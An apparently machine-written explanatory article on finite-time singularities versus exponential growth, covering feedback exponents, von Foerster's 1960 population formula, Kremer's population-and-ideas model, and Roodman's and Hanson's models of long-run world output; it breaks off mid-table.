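# Exponential growth and growth towards a finite-time singularity: how feedback decides between them

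## How exponential growth differs from growth towards a finite-time singularity

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, however large it has become, and it has a finite value at every date. Some quantities grow at a percentage rate that rises with their own size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the rate rises fast enough, the solution to the equation for the quantity grows to infinity as it approaches a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Researchers have applied equations of both kinds to world population, economic output, computing and, most recently, progress in artificial intelligence.

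Two quantities both start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. The first follows dy/dt = 0.02y, where dy/dt is the amount that y gains per year. Its growth rate stays at 2%, so it doubles about every 35 years and reaches 2.7 after 50 years. The second follows dy/dt = 0.02y². Its percentage growth rate is 0.02y, which rises to 4% when y is 2 and 16% when y is 8. It reaches 2 after 25 years, 4 after another 12.5 and 8 after another 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. The solution therefore goes to infinity at year 50 and cannot be continued past that date.

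### The feedback exponent

Both quantities obey the same general equation:

dy/dt = k·y^(1+B)

The percentage growth rate of y is k·y^B, where the constant k scales the rate and B is the feedback exponent. Every doubling of y therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. If B = 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever y does, as in the second example.

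To solve the equation when B is not zero, bring everything that contains y to one side:

y^(−1−B) dy = k dt

Integrating from the starting value y0 at time 0 up to the value y at time t gives

(y0^(−B) − y^(−B)) / B = k·t

and solving for y gives

y(t) = y0·(1 − k·B·y0^B·t)^(−1/B)

If B is positive, the bracket shrinks as time passes. It hits zero, and y becomes infinite, at the date

T = 1/(k·B·y0^B)

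Since k·y0^B is the initial growth rate, the time to the singularity is T = 1/(B × initial growth rate). A quantity that starts growing at 2% a year reaches its singularity after 50/B years. Any positive B, however small, produces a singularity. Growth of this form is called hyperbolic. The best-known date for such a singularity is 13 November 2026, which comes from a formula for world population published in 1960.

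By the same solution, going from y to 2y takes y^(−B)·(1 − 2^(−B))/(k·B), and the next doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long. We can therefore test data by comparing successive doubling times, which stay equal under exponential growth and shrink by a constant factor under hyperbolic growth. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that if B is positive, a quantity that starts growing at 2% a year takes less than the usual 35 years to double, because its growth rate rises along the way.

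With B = 0.5 and the same start, the first doubling takes 29.3 years, and each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. With B = −0.5, the growth rate falls as y rises, so each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. The solution is y = (1 + 0.01t)², which grows forever.

| Feedback exponent B | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 4 | Years to reach 8 | Years to reach 16 | Years to infinity |
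|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 41.4 | 100 | 182.8 | 300 | never |
| 0 | 34.7 | 69.3 | 104.0 | 138.6 | never |
| 0.5 | 29.3 | 50 | 64.6 | 75 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 37.5 | 43.75 | 46.9 | 50 |

Groth, Koch and Steger (2010), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, fit the family with negative exponents to income per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War. In the notation used here, their estimates of B run from −0.17 for the United Kingdom to −1.43 for Germany, which began the period growing at 12.4% a year. They do not conclude that growth in these economies will keep slowing indefinitely, because the same figures could reflect a transition towards steady exponential growth.

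### Feedback that sustains growth and feedback that speeds it up

Exponential growth already involves feedback, since more rabbits have more young and a larger deposit earns more interest. But having more rabbits doesn't make each rabbit breed faster. Growth becomes faster than exponential when the feedback also raises the growth rate per unit.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates the difference with a numerical example. A system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and feeds a tenth of the output, 2 units, back in as new input, so its inputs grow by 1%. Later it has 400 units of input. If these yield 40 units of output, it feeds back 4 and still grows at 1%. If they yield 80, it feeds back 8 and grows at 2%, and with 800 units of input and 320 of output it grows at 4%. Both cases have a feedback loop, but growth accelerates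 only in the second, because doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Here the output quadruples, which corresponds to B = 1.

Most loops of interest run through more than one quantity. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, work out a case with technology A and capital K, in an economy that has a constant workforce and saves a fixed share of its output. With the letters slightly changed, their equations are

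dA/dt = b·A^(1−p)·K^q

dK/dt = a·A^(1−m)·K^m

Here p is positive and measures how much harder further advances become as technology improves, q measures how much capital helps research, and m lies between 0 and 1. If capital is fixed, technology follows the one-variable equation with B = −p. If technology is fixed, capital follows the same equation with B = −(1−m). B is negative in both cases, so neither technology nor capital can sustain even exponential growth by itself.

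When technology and capital each speed the other's growth, an extra doubling of capital multiplies the growth rate of technology by 2^q. Technology then grows faster than it otherwise would, until the increasing difficulty of new advances brings its growth rate back to where it was. By then it has gained q/p extra doublings. Each of these supports one more doubling of capital, because the growth rate of capital depends only on the ratio of A to K. One extra doubling of capital therefore leads to q/p further doublings of capital. The ratio q/p is the loop gain, the factor by which one pass through the feedback loop amplifies or damps a proportional increase, after accounting for diminishing returns. Feedback is efficient when its loop gain exceeds 1, so that it more than offsets the diminishing returns. Johansen and Sornette derive the same threshold algebraically. They look for solutions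 in which technology and capital become infinite on the same date, and find them only when q is greater than p.

Suppose p is 0.5. With q = 0.4, the loop gain is 0.8 and growth slows. With q = 0.5, the gain is exactly 1 and the two quantities settle into exponential growth. With q = 0.6, the gain is 1.2 and there is a singularity, though it may be far off. If m is one third, the exponents that Johansen and Sornette derive make technology grow in proportion to 1/(T − t)^19 near the singularity, as a single quantity with B = 1/19 would. Each doubling is then under 4% shorter than the one before. With q = 1, the loop gain is 2 and each doubling is 13% shorter. A loop gain above 1 makes the growth rate rise, but someone who watched only three or four doublings could easily miss the change.

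### Why exponential growth is common although it is a borderline case

In the one-variable equation, growth is exponential only if B is exactly zero, and in the loop of technology and capital, only if q exactly equals p. Economists call such a requirement a knife-edge condition because the slightest change in the parameter breaks it, so if exponents were drawn at random, exponential growth should never occur.

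An exponent near zero is very hard to tell from zero. If B = 0.01 and the quantity initially grows at 2% a year, the singularity is 5,000 years away, and the first doubling takes 34.5 years instead of the 34.7 it would take under exponential growth. The quantity would have to double a hundred times, growing by a factor of about 10^30, before its doubling time fell by half. Li and colleagues consider progress that arrives as separate improvements at random moments, and ask how many of them an observer must see to tell acceleration from a constant rate. Even if the observer knows the starting rate and the exact size of the suspected acceleration, an exponent one eighth as large requires about four times as many observations when both exponents are small.

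The more important reason is that something outside the loop often sets the growth rate. A standard equation for research is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers, and δ a constant for their productivity. The parameter λ falls below 1 when simultaneous researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly further progress becomes harder as technology advances. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ·L^λ/A^β. Suppose the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year for reasons unconnected with A. If technology grows too fast, the denominator outruns the numerator and the growth rate falls; if technology grows too slowly, the growth rate rises. It settles at λ·n/β. With researchers growing at 2% a year, λ = 1 and β = 2, technology ends up growing at 1% a year, and it would end up growing exponentially with any other positive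 β as well.

This argument still requires the number of researchers to grow exponentially. Jones, in *Population and Ideas* (1998), offers a reason why it might: every model of exponential growth contains an equation in which something grows in exact proportion to itself, and population is a natural place for it because people reproduce in proportion to their number. Jones later derives the rate λ·n/β by combining a growing population with ideas that get harder to find. This moves the knife-edge condition to the birth rate, where the proportionality at least has a biological basis, though birth rates do change. The objection also applies to other forms of growth. Growiec, in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, argues that any model whose path follows an exact mathematical form, including logistic growth, rests on at least one such condition. By the same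 reasoning, exact hyperbolic growth does too.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

The equation dy/dt = k·y^(1+B) leaves no room between exponential growth and a singularity. Other equations do. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example

dy/dt = y·log y

with the natural logarithm and a starting value above 1. The growth rate is log y, which rises without limit. But each doubling of y only adds a fixed amount to it, about 0.69, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling multiplies it. To solve the equation, write u for log y. Then du/dt = u, so u grows exponentially, and y is the exponential of an exponential, y0^(e^t).

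Starting from y = 2, successive doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, because the nth is roughly 1/n and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings happen in a finite time. *Positive Feedback, Memory and the Predictability of Earthquakes* identifies this as the essence of a finite-time singularity.

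Ord states the general test. Let dy/dt = f(y), with f(y) positive at every value from y0 upwards. A small gain dy takes the time dy/f(y), so the climb from y0 to infinity takes

T = ∫ dy/f(y), from y0 to infinity

There is a singularity at T if and only if this integral is finite. For f(y) = k·y^(1+B) with positive B, the integral gives the date derived above. For f(y) = y·log y, the integral grows like log(log y), extremely slowly but without bound, so there is no singularity. For f(y) = y·(log y)², the integral is finite again.

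Double-exponential growth can also occur without a logarithm in the equation. In the earlier equation for research, if ideas get no harder to find (β = 0), the growth rate of technology is δ·L^λ. If the number of researchers, L, grows exponentially for reasons unrelated to technology, so does the growth rate of technology, and technology itself grows double-exponentially. There is no singularity, because technology does not speed up the supply of researchers.

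A rising growth rate is therefore weaker evidence of a finite-time singularity than it looks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the quantity would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would remain finite at every finite time. The integral runs over all values of y up to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range, so anyone who infers a singularity from data has assumed a form for f(y) beyond the data, usually a power law.

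### What an infinity in a model means

No population or economy becomes infinite, so an equation with a singularity must fail before the date of the singularity. Johansen and Sornette treat singularities as idealisations that signal a change of regime. They give the example of a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the idealised mathematics, the coin completes infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin speeds up as predicted until air drag and contact with the table take over, and then it abruptly stops. *Financial bubbles* (2014) gives the similar example of a falling drop, where the neck of liquid holding the drop thins faster and faster until it breaks. In hyperinflation, expectations of higher prices push prices up at an accelerating rate, but *Finite-time singularity in the evolution of hyperinflation episodes* (2008) notes that governments and central banks have to act somewhat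 before the critical date.

Groth and colleagues, following Robert Solow, take the stricter view that B can be positive only during passing phases of development, because otherwise output would become infinite in finite time. Ord thinks a model may succeed over a limited range. The two positions are close, since a passing phase is a limited range. An exponential curve would also eventually outgrow any finite planet, but a hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, so it must fail by then.

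The higher the limit on a quantity, the longer its growth can follow the equation. By the solution above, a quantity reaches M times its starting value after a fraction 1 − M^(−B) of the time to the singularity. In the example with B = 1 and a singularity at year 50, a limit at ten times the starting value stops the growth by year 45. A limit at a thousand times leaves the equation usable until about two and a half weeks before the singularity. Chance also makes the date uncertain. In the random version of the equation that Li and colleagues analyse, the condition for a singularity stays the same, but its date becomes a probability distribution, and the uncertainty about the remaining time does not shrink in proportion to that time. All these equations also assume that feedback acts at once, whereas a real feedback loop takes some time, called its generation time, to complete.

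### Curves that look alike at first

Growth with a limit is usually modelled as logistic growth, dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/C), where C is a ceiling. While y is far below C, the last factor is nearly 1, so growth is almost exactly exponential. With k = 0.02 per year, a starting value of 1 and a ceiling of 1,000, y reaches 7.34 after a century, compared with 7.39 under exponential growth. The curve later bends away from the exponential, passes half the ceiling after about 345 years, and levels off.

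Hyperbolic growth can also have a ceiling. Adding the same last factor to the second of the opening examples gives dy/dt = 0.02·y²·(1 − y/1000). The quantity then reaches 10 after 45.1 years, compared with 45 for the pure hyperbola. At year 50, when the pure hyperbola is infinite, it is about 184. It passes 500 three months later and is close to its ceiling before the end of that year. For most of those 50 years, no one could have inferred the ceiling from the quantity's past values alone.

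Conversely, a curve can start out exponential and turn hyperbolic. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives an equation for such a curve, in which the growth rate has a constant part and a part proportional to y. If the constant part is 2% a year and the other part is 0.02% times y, a quantity that starts at y = 1 reaches 7.9 after a century, close to the 7.4 of pure exponential growth. After two centuries it reaches 118, compared with 55 for pure exponential growth, and the singularity follows about 31 years later.

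## World population and the predicted date of 13 November 2026

The date 13 November 2026 comes from an article that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* in November 1960. They fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population since the time of Christ and found that the curve reached infinity late in 2026. The real population stayed close to their curve for three decades and then fell far behind. It was about 8.3 billion in July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

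### The formula of 1960

Ecologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each fly adds fewer offspring as their number rises, and the population grows logistically. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people differ from flies because they communicate and can form coalitions, so that in the limit humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature. In their view, a larger coalition is more capable, so the growth rate per person should rise with the number of people.

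They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population. This is the general growth equation with B = 1/k. They then collected 24 estimates of past population, leaving out figures that seemed to be copies of one another, and found the best fit by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

Here t is the calendar year. The exponent k was 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes B about 1.01, so the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to the population. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. On the curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity, so the population takes 33 years to double from mid-1960 but only five and a half from the start of 2016.

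The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but its margin of error was ±5.5 years, so the data only narrowed it to between spring 2021 and spring 2032. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the curve reaches a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They conceded that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

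The fit was also close partly because of the estimates available in 1960. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, relies mainly on a later atlas, which puts the population in the year 1 at 170 million, while the formula gives 95 million. The gap narrows to 15% by 1500 and 7% by 1800. Both sets of figures show the acceleration, but the tiny margin of error on the exponent isn't credible.

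### The forecasts and the real population

The table compares the formula with later counts and estimates. The figures for 1960 to 1990 come from Kremer, the one for 2022 from DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, and the last two from Statistics Times. The formula's values are for the middle of each year, except the 2022 value, which is for 15 November, the date the United Nations gave for the population reaching eight billion.

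| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Real population compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7% above |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 12% above |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | 11% above |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 5% above |
| 2022 | 45.4 | 8.00 | 82% below |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 | 94% below |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.30 | 98% below |

For most of this time, the forecast looked better than its critics might have expected. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later *Science* articles on the forecast's progress, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern writes that population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993.

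The growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. Under the formula, average growth should have risen from 1.6% a year in the 1960s to 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. In Kremer's figures it fell from 2.0% to 1.9% and then 1.8%. By 1970 the population was above the formula's prediction, and slower growth took two decades to close the gap. The population was therefore still above the prediction in 1987, although the growth rate, which the formula requires to keep rising, had stopped rising some twenty years before.

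Successive doubling times can mislead too, because they can be equal even when the growth rate changes. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, notes that world population took 121 years to go from 1 to 2 billion, 48 years to reach 4 billion in 1974, and another 48 to reach 8 billion in 2022. She concludes that growth has slowed to "merely exponential". That is true on average, but the growth rate rose from about 1.1% a year in the 1930s to 2.0% in the 1960s, then fell, by DataReportal's figures, to roughly 1.2% in the early 2000s and 0.8% in 2025. The last two doublings took equally long because growth sped up during most of the first and slowed down during the second. At the 2026 rate of 0.83%, another doubling would take 84 years, and the rate is still falling.

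### Why more people meant faster growth

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot did not explain how a larger coalition raises the growth rate. Kremer, an economist, derived the effect from three assumptions about farming, births and ideas.

Let A be the level of technology and p the population. With the amount of land fixed and set to 1, output is

Y = A·p^α

where α is less than 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is therefore A·p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows.

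The assumption about births comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. When income is above some subsistence level, s, the population grows; when income is below it, the population shrinks. If this adjustment is quick, income always returns to s, and the population is whatever the technology can support:

p = (A/s)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer takes α to be about two thirds, so doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people at the same income per person.

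Finally, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs no more to make if a million people use it than if ten do. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them all. If g is each person's research productivity, the growth rate of technology is

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

By the equation for p, the population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Combining the two gives

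dp/dt = (g/(1−α))·p²

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. People have ideas that increase the food supply, and more food supports more people, who have more ideas.

The result doesn't depend on ideas staying equally easy to find. Kremer also considers the more general research equation that Jones proposed, with diminishing returns β and duplication parameter λ. If everyone counts as a potential researcher, the growth rate of technology is proportional to p^λ/A^β. Since A is proportional to p^(1−α), the feedback exponent for population becomes

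B = λ − β(1−α)

With λ = 1, β = 1 and α = 2/3, B is still 2/3. An extra doubling of population leads to λ/β extra doublings of technology, and each of these supports 1/(1−α) doublings of population, so the loop gain here is 3. Ideas can become much harder to find without stopping the acceleration, because each improvement in technology supports so many more people.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 successive growth rates from one million BCE to 1990. In the simplest regression, each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher, and growth at zero population was close to zero, as the model requires. When he estimated the exponent, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the years included and the weight he gave to each period. He advises treating these estimates with caution. Disasters also caused growth to depart from the curve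 for long periods. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death made the world's population smaller in 1400 than in 1200, but the acceleration later resumed.

Kremer uses recent history to argue against the alternative explanation, that technology accelerated by itself and population followed. For technology alone to produce B = 1, its growth rate would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level, so doubling the level would make the growth rate about eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise nearly that much.

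### Regions that the rising sea separated

Kremer explains why populous countries need not be richer, even if more people produce more ideas. Ideas cross borders, and Belgium is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented. A fair test needs regions with no contact. When the ice caps melted at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, the sea flooded land bridges and almost completely separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. These regions began with similar technology, but the larger ones had room for more people, so they should have advanced faster.

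In 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the regions ranked in technology in the same order as in land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as boomerangs and spear-throwers. They had also lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a one in 24 chance of falling into this order. Including Flinders Island, the chance is one in 120.

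Kremer then used the equation to predict population densities. He assumed that every region had the same density in 10,000 BCE and chose the strength of the feedback so that the prediction for the Old World matched its actual density.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Model's people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (chosen to match) |
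| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | not given |

The model fits Australia and Tasmania well, where density hardly changed, but its figure for the Americas is about six times too low. The fit also requires feedback about six times as strong as in the regressions on world population. With feedback that strong, the Old World's population would have been growing at 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite some 73 years later. The order of the regions is better evidence than the fitted numbers, but it comes from only five places, and a larger landmass has other advantages, including more plants and animals to domesticate. The test supports a link between population and ideas but can't establish that B is 1.

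### How the loop broke

Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that world population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the article predicting that date appeared. Kremer's fuller model shows how growth could peak without any slowdown in technology.

The feedback from technology to population has to pass through births and childhoods, so it has a long generation time and population growth has a maximum speed. The simple version leaves this out by assuming that the population adjusts to technology at once. Hart gives a birth rate of 32 per 1,000 people a year for 1960. Even if nobody had died, that rate would have produced growth of only 3.2% a year. The formula required 3.2% by 1996 and 9% by 2016, so growth could not have kept up with it after the mid-1990s even if families had stayed as large as they were in 1960.

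In the model, technology has no such limit on how fast it can grow. As progress accelerates, it eventually outpaces births, and income rises above subsistence instead of returning to it. Kremer cites evidence that population growth first rises with income and then falls. When wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children, particularly women as their earnings rise, and education changes how many children parents want. Once income is high enough, better technology leads to fewer births rather than more. This demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones, breaks the last link in the loop from people to ideas to food and back to people.

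Births per woman have fallen from about five in 1960 to 2.2, by Hart's figures, and the birth rate has halved to 16 per 1,000. Income may not fully explain the decline. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose August 2026 paper is reported in 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), find that fertility is now also falling quickly in poor countries and among less educated people. That counts against the simple rule that births fall only once families become rich. Either way, more food no longer leads to more births, so the loop is broken.

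People still have ideas after the transition, and Kremer finds a single research equation that fits both periods, with λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. A λ above 1 means that people make one another more inventive, for example by gathering in cities. While food determined population, these values gave B = 1.2 − 0.6/3 = 1 and hyperbolic growth. If population instead grows at 1% a year for reasons unrelated to technology, the same equation gives steady technological growth of 1.2 × 1%/0.6 = 2% a year. This shows that growth can change from hyperbolic to exponential with no change in how research works, but it doesn't confirm the model, because Kremer chose the two parameters to match these two facts.

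Kremer attributes the recent slowdown in population growth to rising incomes and lower fertility, rather than to wars, epidemics or environmental collapse. A resource limit did not cause it, though the population curve alone might suggest one. Under a resource limit, growth slows because food or space per person runs short, and people become poorer or die younger. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, credits von Foerster with correctly predicting that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. Hunger remains widespread, but it didn't cause the fall in births.

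The two explanations also imply different futures. A population that follows a logistic curve levels off at its ceiling, whereas one whose families choose to have few children can shrink even while food is plentiful. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of only 9 billion, in 2056. They also think world fertility may fall below replacement level in 2026, the year in which the formula gives an infinite population.

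### A forecast or a warning

As the date approached, writers disagreed about the prediction's purpose. DeGeurin treats it as a forecast and calls it "dead wrong". Javier Birchenall reviewed the prediction's successes and eventual failure in *Science*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that Birchenall overlooks the irony. Rocha discussed the article with von Foerster and remembers that it was meant to show that extrapolation fails when a system can adapt, and to urge people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to.

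In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) goes through von Foerster's papers and still can't say whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character. He even wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science*, then learned that the letter was a joke and had to revise his reply in a hurry.

The article itself supports part of Rocha's account. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years. In the last part, the authors propose a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculate that this would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. They evidently thought that people could stop the population from following the curve. There is less sign that they meant to discredit extrapolation, since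 they praised the accuracy of the fit and expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, until people were "squeezed to death". The article reads most naturally as a conditional forecast that they used as a warning.

In Gibbs's article, Cohen criticises von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The criticism is fair for the equation, but von Foerster's article does discuss smaller families, as something for society to bring about. The proposals it mentions include legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. MacEachern found a letter written to von Foerster in November 1960 by a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was expecting a child she had not planned. She wrote that overpopulation "would soon be regulated" if women could have only the children they wanted. Von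 Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she had written.

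## World output since 10,000 BCE

World population stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but people have kept getting richer. Gross world product, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019. If new ideas depend on the size of the whole economy, not only the number of people, feedback from output to growth could have continued after birth rates fell, and the long record of output should show one accelerating process. The main alternative is that output has grown exponentially at a few very different rates, one after another.

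### An accelerating curve with random shocks

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) extends the general growth equation with a steady loss of productive capacity and a random shock at every moment.

dY = (k·Y^(1+B) − w·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

Here Y is output, w is the rate of loss, dW is a random step that averages zero, and σ sets the size of the shocks. In this equation a shock changes output, which sets the growth rate, so a plague or an early invention affects output from then on. Ordinary curve fitting instead gives each data point a separate error.

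Roodman chose the exponent on the random term so that X = Y^(−B) would follow an equation the mathematician William Feller had solved in 1951. Without shocks or losses, X falls in a straight line, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. With them, X fluctuates randomly, but Feller's solution still gives the exact probability that it has reached zero by any given date. Roodman then looks for the parameter values that make the actual sequence of output figures most probable, taking each figure as the starting point for the next.

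The preferred fit uses 36 figures from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Starting from output in 2019, the median date of the singularity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, not accounting for the chance that the equation is wrong.

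The shocks matter much more over longer periods. In Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the same work, simulated histories start from the output of 10,000 BCE. Output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE in one history and has not by 5000 CE in others, and the median date is 1527 CE.

The estimate of B depends on the data used but stays positive. It falls to 0.43 with yearly figures after 1950 instead of one per decade, and rises to 0.63 if the series with one figure per decade is extended back to one million BCE. Roodman also scaled the oldest figures up and down by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by less. B then ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 and the median date from 2050 to 2043.

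### Growth since 1820 compared with the model

When the model is fitted only to figures up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was refitted each time to include the earlier growth. The figures since 1990 are all low relative to the predictions. If the shocks were independent, as the model assumes, such runs of high and low results would be unlikely.

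The slow recent growth also keeps moving the projected singularity later. When Roodman ends the series in 2000, the median date is 2031. With data through 2019, it is 2047.

Davidson (2021), in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, points out that the model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%. World output had grown by about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades, and the richest economies by about 2%. The model predicts growth from the level of output and does not separately account for recent growth rates. Davidson lowered the model's starting growth rate to these observed rates and recalculated when growth would reach 30% a year. The middle column of the table applies the formula T = 1/(B × growth rate), which ignores shocks and losses.

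| Growth rate in 2020 | Years to the singularity with B = 0.55 | Davidson's median year for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (the fitted model) | 26 | 2043 |
| 3.5% (world average over 20 years) | 52 | about 2075 |
| 2% (richest economies) | 91 | about 2110 or later |

Davidson warns that these corrections may go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow. Even so, the 2047 date depends on a growth rate twice the real one.

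### What feeds back into output

Roodman also gives an economic account of the feedback. Output depends on technology, capital, people, skills and a fixed stock of natural resources, and some of the output is reinvested in everything except the resources. In Roodman's example, doubling capital, people and skills together multiplies output by 2^0.9, slightly less than two. Better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more capital, people and skills, and these raise output again. The successive gains, counted in doublings, add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the first, so one doubling of technology eventually supports ten doublings of output.

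A doubling of output, in turn, produces 1/β doublings of technology, where β measures how quickly progress gets harder when research input is counted in money. The loop gain is therefore 10/β. Roodman estimates β at about 4 from American data for 1930 to 2015. That makes the loop gain 2.5, so growth would accelerate even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

That result depends on higher output producing more people. This link ended with the demographic transition, which Davidson dates to about 1880. If population is held fixed in Roodman's example, one doubling of technology supports only about two and a half doublings of output. If β is 4, the loop gain drops to about 0.6 and growth slows. Davidson allows that advanced AI could restore the link by adding to the supply of researchers, but we can't tell from past output when that would happen.

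### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. Besides the delays in any real feedback loop, he notes that the equation leaves out how people would change their consumption and investment as growth sped up, and how the energy reaching the Earth's surface from the Sun and the planet's interior limits the economy.

To explore the last point, Roodman added natural resources that renew slowly and are used up by economic activity. In the simulation, output begins to explode as before, then resources collapse and output falls to zero. The numbers are only illustrative, and people would presumably react before the end. But the same feedback produces both the boom and the collapse, and no quantity becomes infinite. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly regular growth suggest, and that it could surge or collapse.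 This conclusion assumes that the feedback still operates, but it doesn't depend on the date of 2047.

### A sequence of exponential phases

The economist Robin Hanson explained the same long acceleration with growth rates that never change. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, adds four exponentials together:

Y = a·2^(t/230,000) + b·2^(t/860) + c·2^(t/58) + d·2^(t/15)

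Here t is in years, and a, b, c and d are the starting sizes of the four terms. The fast-growing terms are present from the beginning but are at first far too small to notice. The growth rate of the total is the average of the four rates, weighted by the size of each term. It therefore climbs from one plateau to the next but never exceeds the fastest of the four rates, so the total has no singularity.

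Hanson could not say what the term with a doubling time of 58 years stood for, and it seemed to serve only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. A second version drops this term and combines the phases as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are the old and new parts of the economy. This is a simple sum when a = 1. A large a makes the switch abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very slow. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for the same land and labour. It has a = 0.094 for the change to industry, which suggests that industry and the older economy helped each other.

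| Phase | Doubling time in the sum | Doubling time in the second version | Date it became the largest part (sum; second version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE in both |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4700 BCE; 4856 BCE |
| Unexplained | 58 years | none | 1730; none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 1903; 2020 |

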